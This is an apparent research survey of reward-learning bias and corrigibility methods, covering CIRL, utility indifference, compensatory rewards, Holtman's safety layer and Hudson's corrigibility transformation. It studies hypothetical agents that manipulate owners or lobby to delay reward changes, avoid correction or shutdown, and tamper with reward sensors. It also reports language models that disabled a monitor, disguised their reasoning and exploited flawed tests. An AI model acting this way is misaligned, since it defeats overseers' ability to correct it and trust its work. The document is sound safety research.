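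Jessica Taylor, also in the comments, gave an example. A robot believes with probability 0.4 that a person likes heroin, which is worth 5 to them if they do and $-5$ if they don't. It also believes that, whether or not it gives them any, they will then report their preference correctly 80% of the time. Giving heroin is worth $0.4\times5-0.6\times5=-1$, and the robot expects to learn the same amount either way, so it gives none. Its model is wrong about what heroin does to people, since it predicts that a person who has just had some would probably still say they disliked it, but this mistake gives it no motive to manipulate anyone.

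Taylor suggested that the robot would reach Armstrong's result only if it used two models that disagree, one to predict what people do and the other to infer what they want. If the first model correctly predicts that a person given heroin will say they like it, and the second still treats that statement as 80% reliable, the robot's belief that the statement is true will rise from 0.4 to 8/11. Giving heroin then appears to be worth about 2.3. Taylor knew of nobody who had advocated learning human values this way.

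Armstrong answered that the robot could have accurate predictions and a single consistent model. If it assumes that people always act rationally, and knows that they refuse heroin but ask for more after being forced to take it, it can conclude that people like heroin *when someone has forced it on them*. Similarly, if someone points a gun at a person to make them say they are happy, a robot that assumes rationality will conclude that the person enjoys being threatened.

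The household robot can make the same mistake. Suppose it believes that owners always answer truthfully, and has learned from other homes how they answer each question. It knows that 40 owners in every 100 would say "tidy" to the plain question but "cook" to the leading one. If both answers are true, these owners must want cooking only once somebody has suggested it. The robot therefore believes that every 100 owners include three fixed kinds: 50 who want cooking, 40 who want it only if asked the leading question, and 10 who want tidying.

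| What the robot does first | Value under the original learning rule | Value to a Bayesian that knows the question is leading | Value to a Bayesian that believes every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks the plain question | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Asks the leading question | 9.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The robot in the last column follows Bayes' rule, and on average its belief about what kind of owner it has doesn't change, so its learning is formally unbiased. It still asks the leading question and gets the same 9.0 as the biased robot, and 40 out of 100 owners get a dinner they didn't want.

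Armstrong's later post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* describes the general case. The robot's first move may be manipulative, and the human pursues one reward function if it is and another if it isn't. The standard game cannot express this as a single reward, because its rewards depend only on the current state and actions. If the designers let rewards depend on the whole history, a compound reward fits the human's behaviour perfectly, and the robot is technically immune to bias. Armstrong objects that the human does not hold this compound reward, and that the robot still chooses in practice which half of it applies. That choice also depends on how much each half is worth compared with the other, which only the prior determines, because doubling all the rewards in one half would leave the human's best actions unchanged.

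One commenter replied that the problem is the game's model of the human. Both players see the whole state of the world, and only $\theta$, which cannot change, is hidden from the robot. The model therefore cannot represent the robot changing the person's mind. Adding a hidden mental state that the robot's actions could affect would let the robot distinguish a changed mind from a newly revealed preference, but it would still need to know which of the person's two states to trust.

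### Training the actor but not the update rule

The argument resumed in May 2020, when Rohin Shah set out one side of it in his Alignment Newsletter review of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In his example, a robot serves fruit to Alice, who prefers apples. The robot infers that she likes whichever fruit she eats, and it finds apples easier to grasp. If its training rewards it according to what it finally infers, it will learn to throw away the bananas so that Alice has to eat an apple. Shah argued that the designers had trained the part of the robot that acts but not the rule that updates its beliefs, so the acting part learned to manipulate the rule. In an assistance game, training instead maximises expected reward under the prior, which improves the acting and the inference together.

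Armstrong's earlier post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, responded to comments by Shah and Charlie Steiner. Shah's comment had made the same point about training. The post argues that no part of the agent has to trick another, because once both parts know how people respond to heroin, they can agree on a reward function under which forcing heroin on people is right. Some legitimate preferences also have this conditional form. A patient may want an operation only if they consent to it, which gives the robot a reason to obtain their consent, and the designers still have to say which kinds of persuasion are acceptable. Armstrong compares a robot that gently talks someone into trying strawberries, which they come to love, with one that forces heroin on them, since in both cases the person ends up endorsing what they first refused.

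Steiner's comment suggested that the heroin problem applies more to ordinary IRL, where the robot only observes. In CIRL, a person who knew that a second dose would be best for them would try to tell the robot so. Armstrong granted that this makes CIRL slightly safer, since the person can also say that they don't want heroin. But a very capable robot could predict what they would say in every situation, and its actions would then depend on the assumptions that connect behaviour to reward.

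Shah answered that the original point was narrower. A robot with an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig its learning *relative to that game's prior*, though a bad prior can still lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong agreed when the prior is about something the robot cannot influence, but warned that some rules only appear to meet this condition. For example, "Start at 50–50 between cake and death, then update on what the programmer says" seems to describe a prior and an update, but an agent can rig it completely.

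By the end, the two sides disagreed about little of substance. Christiano and Shah are right that Bayesian updating on a fixed reward removes bias as the theory defines it. But the theory defines bias relative to the robot's own model, which can be wrong. If the robot misclassifies owners who wanted their houses tidied, they are no better off than if it had manipulated them.

### When the model of the human is wrong

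A robot cannot learn for itself how people's statements relate to the true reward because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it never observes that reward. Its designers have to specify the relation. They usually assume that people act roughly rationally, which gives them little basis for predicting how people behave after the robot has interfered with them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that without some assumption about how people are irrational, a robot can learn nothing about their rewards from what they do. Even ordinary uncertainty about one's own preferences can cause problems. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the human was still finding out which options they liked, and a robot that ignored this could do worse than no robot.

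Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined how a wrong model affects a human's ability to correct a robot. Earlier work had shown that a robot unsure of its reward has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Carey's robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The human recommends actions, and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendations. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A robot with the error calculates the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$.

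The safe action is worth 1, while the risky action is worth 2 if $\theta=0$ and $-50$ if $\theta=1$, so a correct robot needs the human's advice to choose between them. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 if $\theta=0$ and 54 if $\theta=1$. Both values are greater than 1, so nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice. The robot is faulty and $\theta=1$ in 5% of cases, and in those cases it causes a loss of 50. Even with the best possible result in every other case, the average is $-1.05$. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the robot calculates that shutting down is worse.

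If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown. This earns 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the robot can take a route that avoids the button. Under one proposed safeguard, the robot follows orders for a trial period and takes over only if its model predicts them well. Carey shows that this fails when the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one. The robot sees the human choose what looks like the same action every time, so it passes the test and then always performs the bad version.

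None of this involves bias. The faulty robot has no incentive to change what the human says, because the human's statements make no difference to it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even when the prior or reward function contains errors.

### Judging plans by the present estimate

Shah had made the second reply earlier, in a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. The agent might be safe even with a biased learning process if it chose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and updated the estimate only after seeing the result. Armstrong replied that the estimate depends on the agent's actions. This is a problem if the estimate depends on the agent's plans, as some interim posteriors do. It is less of a problem if the designer sets the estimate based on the history so far, because the agent cannot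 change its past.

Everitt and colleagues call this approach current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs for programs that can rewrite their own code. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function installed at that time. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ over future steps, so it can gain by changing later reward functions. A current-reward-function optimiser deciding at time $k$ instead maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, so it evaluates all future states with its current reward function. Its behaviour then depends on whether it takes into account that it may later use a different function.

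Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the mistake when the agent passes by, and the agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function directly. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A second agent evaluates the future with its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. A third plans as if its current function would always guide it, so it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles. It receives the correction and collects diamonds.

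The household robot example shows what happens to the incentive to ask questions. Under the robot's current probabilities, the average reward function gives 5 for cooking and 0.5 for tidying.

| What the robot does first | Value if it foresees that its later self will follow the new estimate | Value if it ignores this |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Asks the plain question | 2.65 | 4.9 |
| Asks the leading question | 4.45 | 4.9 |
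| Sets the switch to "cook" | 5 | 5 |
| Sets the switch to "tidy" | 0.5 | 5 |

Neither robot gains anything from the switch or the leading question, but neither would choose to ask the plain question. The robot that looks ahead would give up as much as 2.25 to stop its owner from volunteering an answer, because "tidy" would make its later self do a job that it now values at 0.5. The other robot would listen to an answer but wouldn't give up 0.1 to get one. A Bayesian robot also starts from today's odds, but it values tidying more highly if its owner says "tidy", because an owner who says that probably wants tidying. The other two robots ignore this connection because they score everything by the average function.

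The choice between the two versions depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about an agent that resists correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the training method may determine which version results. Q-learning values an action by assuming the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best, so it may naturally ignore later changes. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that uses the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account. Even the version that ignores changes is safe only under certain assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

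Everitt and colleagues also propose a combined design in which the agent learns about a fixed true reward, as in CIRL, but ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process. The agent still has an incentive to ask questions, and if the learning goes wrong, it won't resist when the user replaces the learning process. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies the principle of judging changes by the current objective to practical reinforcement learning algorithms.

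### Allowing only actions that keep beliefs consistent

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an agent that always maximises according to its latest beliefs, but rejects this design because the agent would try to avoid learning and might even remove its own ability to learn. The paper's alternative agent judges outcomes by the beliefs it will hold afterwards, as Armstrong's learners do, but can choose only from a restricted set of actions.

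The agent takes an action that leads to a state $s$. A person with the true utility function $u^*$ sends the reward $u^*(s)$, but the agent reads this reward through a sensor it may have tampered with. The agent assigns probability $B(r\mid s)$ to the sensor showing $r$ and probability $C(r\mid s)$ to the true reward being $r$. It calculates $C(r\mid s)$ from its prior $C(u)$ over utility functions. An action is *consistency-preserving* if $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state the action might lead to.

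Seeing a reward $r$ multiplies the agent's belief in $u$ by $C(r\mid s,u)/C(r\mid s)$, where the numerator is 1 if $u$ gives the state that reward and 0 if it doesn't. To average this multiplier over the rewards the sensor might show, we weight it by $B(r\mid s)$, which cancels with the denominator. This leaves the sum of the numerators over all possible rewards, which is 1 because $u$ gives each state exactly one reward. The expected posterior for $u$ therefore equals the prior, so the action has no bias. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering with the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

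In the worked example, a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a function that scores a loss as $-1$ and 1/3 to one that scores it as $+1$. Both score a neutral position as 0. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at $+1$. This makes it certain of the second function, which scores the loss as $+1$. The restriction rules this out because the sensor is certain to show $+1$, while the prior gives that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing without tampering with the sensor has an expected value of $-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

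These are the two models that Taylor found odd, one to predict the evidence and one to interpret it. The restriction permits only actions on which they agree. Everitt and Hutter expect the method to extend to learning from human behaviour. It would allow the household robot to ask the plain question, which gets the answer "cook" as often as the prior predicts, but not the leading question, which gets "cook" 90% of the time instead of 50%.

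The designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering, but the two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out $C(u)$ from the agent's predictions in a few states known to be safe. In their toy experiment, with ten possible utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, all the actions the restricted agent was permitted to take left the sensor accurate.

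Tampering can still pass the test if it preserves the probabilities. If the chess agent thought its two functions equally likely, a sensor that reversed every reward would show $+1$ after a loss half the time, as the prior predicts, and the agent would learn the wrong function. Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent gains nothing by doing this, and that tampering rarely happens by accident.

Everitt and Hutter's proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it does not settle how the restriction would work over a long conversation with an owner. The restriction also rules out even small mismatches with the prior. A question that gets the answer "cook" 51% of the time, when the prior predicts 50%, is ruled out just as the switch is, however much the robot would learn from the answer. They left open whether approximate agreement between the two sets of beliefs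 would be enough.

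## Compensatory rewards that cancel the gain from bias

Compensatory rewards remove the gain from biased actions but leave every action available, unlike Everitt and Hutter's restriction, which takes biased actions away from the agent. When the agent's reward function changes, the agent receives an extra reward equal to what it would have gone on to earn under the old function, minus what it now expects to earn under the new one. This extra reward is negative if the new function is easier to score well on and positive if it is harder, so the change leaves the agent's expected total reward the same.

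Before the household robot learns anything, its best plan is to cook, which is worth 5 at even odds. If its posterior for "cook" rises to 1, cooking is worth 10, so its compensation is $5-10=-5$. If the posterior falls to 0, its best plan is to tidy, which is worth 1, so its compensation is $5-1=4$. Reward plus compensation is 5 in both cases, so the robot gains nothing by setting its switch to "cook" and loses nothing when its owner says "tidy". The compensation doesn't depend on what the robot does next, so a robot that has learned "tidy" still has a reason to tidy.

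Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gives a general formula. If an agent with reward function $R_0$ and policy $\pi_0$ is to switch to $R_1$ and $\pi_1$, the compensation is

$$C=V(R_0\mid\pi_0)-V(R_1\mid\pi_1),$$

where $V$ is the agent's own estimate of its expected reward. The estimate has to be the agent's own. Suppose the designers calculate the compensation as if cooking were worth 10 under "cook", but the robot knows a recipe worth 12. Doing nothing and then cooking is worth 6 to it, while setting the switch to "cook" is worth $12-5=7$, so it sets the switch.

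The formula also covers cases where only the policy changes, such as when a person takes over the controls for a while. Q-learning's estimates don't depend on what the agent actually does next, so the two terms are equal and no compensation is needed. SARSA's estimates do depend on that, so it needs compensation. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) derives a correction that makes SARSA learn as if nobody had intervened.

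### From a detonator to a change of values

Compensation began as a way to keep control of a dangerous AI. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an imagined AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. A capable AI would foresee this and take control of the detonator first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so.

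In Armstrong's construction, a chance event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off. Let $E$ be a set of possible worlds with the same history up to that event. It divides into $E_1$, where the explosives go off, and $E_0$, where they don't. Let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be the average utility in each part according to the AI's original utility function $u$. The new function $v$ is the same as $u$ in the worlds without an explosion. In the others it is

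$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0).$$

The average of $v$ over $E_1$ is then $U(E_1)-U(E_1)+U(E_0)=U(E_0)$, so the AI expects the same utility whichever way the event turns out. Armstrong proves that its decisions before the event don't depend on how likely an explosion is. The designers can therefore make an explosion almost certain without giving the AI a reason to prevent it. This method requires them to be able to modify $u$ but not to understand it.

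The event has to stay uncertain until it happens. If the AI worked out that an explosion was inevitable, $U(E_0)$ would be an average over worlds with a total probability of zero, so computing it would mean dividing zero by zero. This is one reason Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement. Armstrong also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might drop the adjustment, for example if another agent threatened to blow up any AI that had it.

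In the 2015 paper on motivated value selection, Armstrong applied the same correction to a change of utility function. The agent is pursuing $u$ when a signal tells it to pursue $v$. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Let $u\to v$ be the event that the signal gets through and $u\to u$ the event that the device blocks it. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility becomes

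$$v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u),$$

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The device is there so that the last term, the utility the agent would have expected if it had kept $u$, refers to something that could really happen. The formula also requires that the agent can produce only a bounded amount of utility.

Armstrong proves that this agent acts purely for $u$ before the change and purely for $v$ afterwards. Before the change, it is indifferent between becoming a $v$-maximiser and becoming a $w$-maximiser if it can choose without losing any $u$, and it is indifferent to making $v$ easier to satisfy. It plans for $u$ as though the change would never come. Suppose it can raise $u$ by 1 now or by 2 later, and knows that it will have switched to $v$ by then. It waits for the 2 but never collects it, because it no longer cares about $u$ when the time comes.

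Armstrong acknowledges that this indifference has drawbacks. The agent will give up anything it may value in future for a tiny gain by its present values. It also has no motive to maintain the mechanism that gives it new values, and it might build other agents that lack this mechanism.

### Full and partial compensation for the household robot

Full compensation removes the household robot's incentive to learn along with its incentive to bias. The table compares full compensation with a weaker correction, which subtracts $9q$ from the robot's reward, where $q$ is the final probability the robot assigns to "cook".

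| What the robot does first | No compensation | Full compensation | Subtracting $9q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Asks the plain question | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Asks the leading question | 9.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Sets the switch to "tidy" | 1 | 5 | 1 |

With full compensation, every state of belief has a value of 5, so the options differ only in how much reward the robot gives up to take them. Asking reduces its reward by 0.1, so it never asks. It would not give up any reward to repair a broken intercom that its owner uses to give instructions, and it would take the intercom apart if it had any use for the pieces. A robot that judges every plan by its present estimate and ignores later changes to that estimate would assign the same values and behave the same way. The compensated robot does foresee those changes, but it receives reward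 that offsets them.

The weaker correction is meant to keep the incentive to learn. With perfect information the robot expects $1+9q$, so subtracting $9q$ makes both certain outcomes worth 1. At even odds and without further information, it expects $5-4.5=0.5$. It now gains 0.4 by asking the plain question and nothing extra by asking a leading one. The subtraction also removes the motive for refusing to ask. If the robot knows its owner will say "tidy", it now gets 0.9 by asking and only 0.5 by not asking.

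However, the robot does even better by setting its own switch, in either direction, because this is worth 1, compared with 0.9 for asking. If the designers removed the switch, the robot would ask, but it would be indifferent between the plain question and the leading one, even though the plain question serves owners better.

We can see why by extending the correction to any number of candidates. Let $q_i$ be the final probability of candidate $R_i$, and let $V_i$ be the most the agent could expect to earn if it were certain of $R_i$. Subtracting $V_i$ from each $R_i$ gives the agent a total of

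$$\max_{\text{plans}}\;\sum_i q_i\,\big(R_i(\text{plan})-V_i\big).$$

No plan can beat $V_i$ under $R_i$, so this total is never above zero. It reaches zero whenever the agent is certain of any one candidate. For the household robot, the correction subtracts 10 from "cook" and 1 from "tidy". The results are the entries in the table's last column, each reduced by 1. The agent loses only by remaining uncertain, so it looks for the easiest way to become certain. The learning process is still biased, because subtracting a constant from each candidate is an affine relabelling and does not change the learning rule.

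The constants also have to be right. If a faulty oven makes the best dinner worth only 8, certainty about "cook" is worth $8-9=-1$ and certainty about "tidy" is still worth 1, so the robot sets its switch to "tidy".

Armstrong considered a compensatory reward that would bring the two certain outcomes to the same level, removing the bias and preserving the desire to learn. However, Armstrong reported that the approach seemed to have many problems and that no version of it worked yet. Armstrong and Jan Leike returned to the subject in a 2016 workshop paper, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Krakovna (2016) writes in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* that the paper studies the incentives of an agent that learns about its reward function while maximising reward, and discusses some ways to reduce the incentive to manipulate the learning.

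An extra reward of this kind is closely related to a penalty on bias. The robot's final $q$ is its starting value plus all later changes, so subtracting 9 times the bias at each step is equivalent on average, apart from a constant, to subtracting $9q$ at the end.

### Other ways to make an agent indifferent

Armstrong and O'Rourke place compensation within a wider family of methods with three aims. The first is *event-dependent reward*, in which an event determines which reward function applies but the agent has no motive to influence the event. The second is *effective disbelief*, in which the agent acts as if some event could never happen. The third, which compensation provides, is *seamless transition* from one reward function to another.

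In one example, a robot works at a concert venue that sells alcohol. It gives adults a wristband at the entrance, then serves people wearing one at the bar. Half the people who arrive are adults, and the robot's impression of a person's age is right two times out of three. It can check someone's ID for a penalty of 1. A human later checks 1% of the people at random, corrects any wrong wristbands and penalises the robot by 1 for each one. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

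If the robot were rewarded only for its work at the door, it would give wristbands to the people who looked like adults. Once it is also rewarded for drinks, this policy earns an average of about 0.50 per person, whereas giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99. The wristband indicates how the robot should treat a customer, and the robot controls who gets one, so this is the same problem as the household robot's switch.

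An agent can safely use an event $X$ to choose between two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_0$, if the probability of $X$ is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The agent can then maximise $I_XR_1+(1-I_X)R_0$, where $I_X$ is the probability that $X$ happened. Whether a customer has a wristband is not such an event, because the robot can give out wristbands. The *policy counterfactual* instead uses whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had followed a fixed default policy. If the default policy is to check everybody's ID, the answer depends only on whether the customer is an adult, which the robot cannot change. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults.

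The default policy can perform badly in practice. If the robot checks everyone at the door and repeats the same action at the bar, where it serves people at random, it earns an average of $-1$. The policy only has to be one that would produce the right answer, and the agent's model of the world has to be good enough to work out what that answer would have been. The drawback is that people lose direct control. A manager could not change the robot's reward by putting a wristband on someone, because the real wristband is only evidence about the customer's age.

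With the *causal counterfactual*, the robot's reward at the bar depends only on customers whose ID a human has checked. It earns 1 for serving a checked adult and loses 1 for serving a checked minor. The robot usually cannot tell whether a check took place, but when it sees a wristband, it knows that the customer is not a checked minor, because the human would have removed the wristband. If the customer looked like an adult and the robot gave out the wristband itself, the probability that they are a checked adult is only 2/299. Serving them is still worthwhile, because it carries no risk of losing reward. Giving out extra wristbands earns nothing, since that changes neither the customers' ages nor who gets checked.

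This method needs a check that the agent cannot influence or rule out, and that always agrees with the event it stands in for. A household robot would need a similar check, such as an independent caller who asks a few randomly chosen owners what they want and overrides whatever the robot has recorded.

Effective disbelief also relies on an event $Z$ that the agent cannot influence. The designers give the agent a constant reward $c$ whenever $Z$ happens and its normal reward otherwise. Its expected reward is then

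$$P(Z)\,c+P(\text{not }Z)\,V_{\text{not }Z},$$

where $V_{\text{not }Z}$ is what it expects if $Z$ doesn't happen. Its actions affect only this last factor, so it plans as if $Z$ were impossible, without holding any false belief. In the same way, a gambler whose winnings are fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds. If $Z$ is "no human checks this customer", the concert robot acts as if a human will check everyone. Giving a wristband to a minor then sells no drinks, because the human would take it away. Guessing from looks loses 1/3 on average and checking ID loses 1, so the robot guesses.

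For a seamless transition after step $t$, Armstrong and O'Rourke use the compensation

$$C=V^*(R,h_{t+1})-V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the most the agent could still have earned under the old function $R$, and the second is what it expects to earn under the new function $R'$ with its own policy $\pi_A$. Before the change, the agent adds the compensation to the reward it expects from $R'$. The two $R'$ terms cancel, leaving $V^*(R,h_{t+1})$, so the agent behaves as an ideal $R$-maximiser until the change. Afterwards, it has already received the compensation, so only $R'$ affects its choices. If the concert robot moves from a door reward to a bar reward with this compensation, it gives wristbands to people who look like adults, then serves whoever is wearing one.

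Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this scheme is unstable, because an agent that deleted $C$ would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest multiplying the second term by $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. This gives the agent a slight incentive to keep the compensation, but also a slight preference about which function it gets. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, setting the household robot's switch to "cook" would be worth $10+5-9.9=5.1$, compared with 5 for leaving the switch alone and keeping its present function. The robot loses no reward by using the switch, so this small margin is enough for it to do so.

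### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, built compensation into an agent whose reward function people can replace as often as they like. The agent has a permanent *container* reward function, which calculates its reward using a replaceable *payload* function. Authorised people upload new payload functions through an input terminal. Without compensation, the agent would have a reason to manipulate them into uploading a function that pays enormous rewards. Holtman could have added penalties for manipulation, but with so much reward at stake the agent would have a strong motive to find loopholes in them. The container function instead gives the agent

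$$R_{\text{new}}(x,x')+V^*_{\text{old}}(s)-V^*_{\text{new}}(s)$$

at each step. Here $R_{\text{new}}$ is the current payload function, applied to the world before and after the step. The other terms are the most the agent could earn from the current state $s$ under the previous and current payload functions. They cancel unless somebody has just uploaded a new function.

Holtman proves two properties for agents that plan perfectly with a correct model of the world. The agent always takes the action it would take if its current payload function were never going to change. It is also indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. The first property requires the terminal to keep an accurate record of the previous payload function. The second also requires that the copy of the signal inside the agent's processor affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.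 The physical terminal is part of the rest of the world, so an agent that needs spare parts may still take the terminal apart.

Holtman tested the layer on a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. The first payload function gives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and upload a function that gives $-2$ for each one. In each step, the agent can build ten cars of either type, or build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its resources to lobby people to delay the upload. Each step of lobbying reduces its reward by 2, because it builds one fewer petrol car. Each step of delay increases its reward by 10, because ten petrol cars bring 20 under the first function and ten electric cars bring 10 under the second.

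In the simulations, the agent without compensation lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and if its influence was strong enough, people never uploaded the new function. With compensation, it did not lobby at any of the eight levels of influence Holtman tried. It built petrol cars until the upload and electric cars afterwards.

In a second simulation, Holtman added a rule that if the factory kept building petrol cars after the upload, people would conclude that something was broken and disable the petrol machinery. The compensated agent now lobbied to delay the upload when each lobbying step delayed it by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps, although the agent met Holtman's formal definition of indifference at every level of influence. The cause is the term $V^*_{\text{old}}$, which measures how well the agent would do if it carried on building petrol cars after the upload. In that imagined future,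 people disable its petrol machinery, so the compensation no longer covers everything the agent would have earned without an upload, and the agent gains by delaying it. The lobbying stopped at higher levels of influence, where the imagined agent could hold people off with less effort.

Because the agent plans as if the payload function will never change, it also prepares poorly for the change. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that keeps awarding grants under a failed policy until the day the policy ends. In one simulation, the agent stopped production for the last step before the upload to install better petrol machinery, which it then never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on the electric machinery, which broke down after three steps of making electric cars and left the factory idle for the rest of the run.

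Holtman restored the maintenance by adding a term to the first payload function that penalised the agent by 10,000 if it lost the ability to earn at least 5 from building electric cars. A more general version would penalise the loss of abilities needed for a long list of possible future payload functions. The household robot would need a similar term to stop it from throwing away the mop while it expects to cook. These terms protect only the abilities that the designers think of in advance.

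The layer also works for an agent that is still learning how the world behaves. Such an agent is indifferent to the terminal's signals from the moment someone switches it on, because the indifference comes from how it calculates reward and not from anything it has to learn. Holtman's scheme suits settings where people notice mistakes and send corrections, but it gives the agent no reason to ask for them.

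### Rewarding an agent for accepting changes

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) looks for a reward that makes an agent prefer to accept changes, not just be indifferent to them. Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes that arrive through designated channels. Hudson objects that Holtman's compensation has a problem similar to that of an earlier design, which worked only if the model of the world left out the agent and its shutdown signals.

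Hudson's method first gives the agent a free option to reject any change. It is then never worth paying to prevent a change in some other way, such as disabling a button. The agent's new reward for choosing an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a\text{ and reject})+\delta\cdot[\text{the agent chose to accept}].$$

The first term is what the agent predicts it would earn under its original goal if it took the action and rejected any change. The agent is credited with this amount whether it accepts or rejects the change, and it gets the small bonus $\delta$ if it chooses to accept. It receives the whole reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and does not weigh later rewards, so long-term consequences count only through the prediction.

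Suppose the household robot's original goal is the average reward function, which gives 5 for cooking and 0.5 for tidying, and its owner is about to tell it which job to do. Under the original goal, a robot that couldn't reject the instruction would lock the owner out, even though doing so reduces its reward by 0.1. Under the new reward, starting to cook and accepting any change is worth $5+\delta$, starting to cook and rejecting changes is worth 5, and locking the owner out is worth at most $4.9+\delta$. The robot therefore starts cooking and will stop if the owner says "tidy". It still won't ask what the owner wants, because asking is also worth $4.9+\delta$.

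The bonus is for being willing to accept a change, and the agent gets it whether or not a change arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible for any original goal that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. The agent also performs as well as it would under the original goal until someone requests a change, assuming that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. The agent may still block changes if doing so doesn't lower its reward, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the channel always does.

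Hudson compared this reward with simpler ones in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a target had to cross tiles that might send it a shutdown command. It was supposed to obey the tile that was a designated channel and disable the one that was not. Agents trained with the new reward usually did this, while those trained with ordinary rewards, with bonuses for receiving changes, or with obedience hard-coded almost never did. In the second gridworld, an agent earned reward for picking fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. A large bonus for receiving changes worked nearly as well as the new reward, but agents trained with it often ignored ripe fruit next to them and sought a goal change instead.

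Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their written reasoning revealed that they intended to cheat. When the instructions told them only to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the new goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and their attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92% of the tasks, because the new goal keeps the original aim of passing the tests.

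## Correcting the posterior so that its expectation stays fixed

Full compensation removes the household robot's reason to bias its learning, but also its reason to ask its owner anything. *The best value indifference method (so far)* (Armstrong, 2017) changes what the agent learns instead of compensating it afterwards. The agent acts on a corrected reward posterior, which none of its actions can shift on average. An honest answer can still change this posterior substantially, so the robot still has a reason to ask.

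The correction was developed in response to problems with two earlier designs for an event that decides which reward function applies. These were the *causal counterfactual*, illustrated by the concert robot's random ID checks, and the *evidential counterfactual*.

### Counting only rare accidents

A causal counterfactual can also work with a button that people press to change the agent's reward function. Very occasionally, a quantum event pushes the button down, or stops it from going down when somebody presses it. The agent cares only about these cases, where pressing or guarding the button makes no difference, so it has no reason to do either.

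Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal definition replaces the event $X$ and its absence with two such events, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, and the agent maximises $I_{Y_1}R_1+I_{Y_0}R_0$. $Y_1$ must never be more probable than $X$ would be if the agent did all it could to prevent $X$. Once $X$ is impossible, so is $Y_1$, and the agent maximises $R_0$.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes how the agent can accept a bet it will almost certainly lose. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the two kinds of accident. In the cases it cares about, the button then goes down half the time, whether or not anyone is pressing it. If both its reward functions value money equally, the agent would accept a bet that pays 3 if the button stays up and costs 2 if it goes down, even with a person's finger already on the button.

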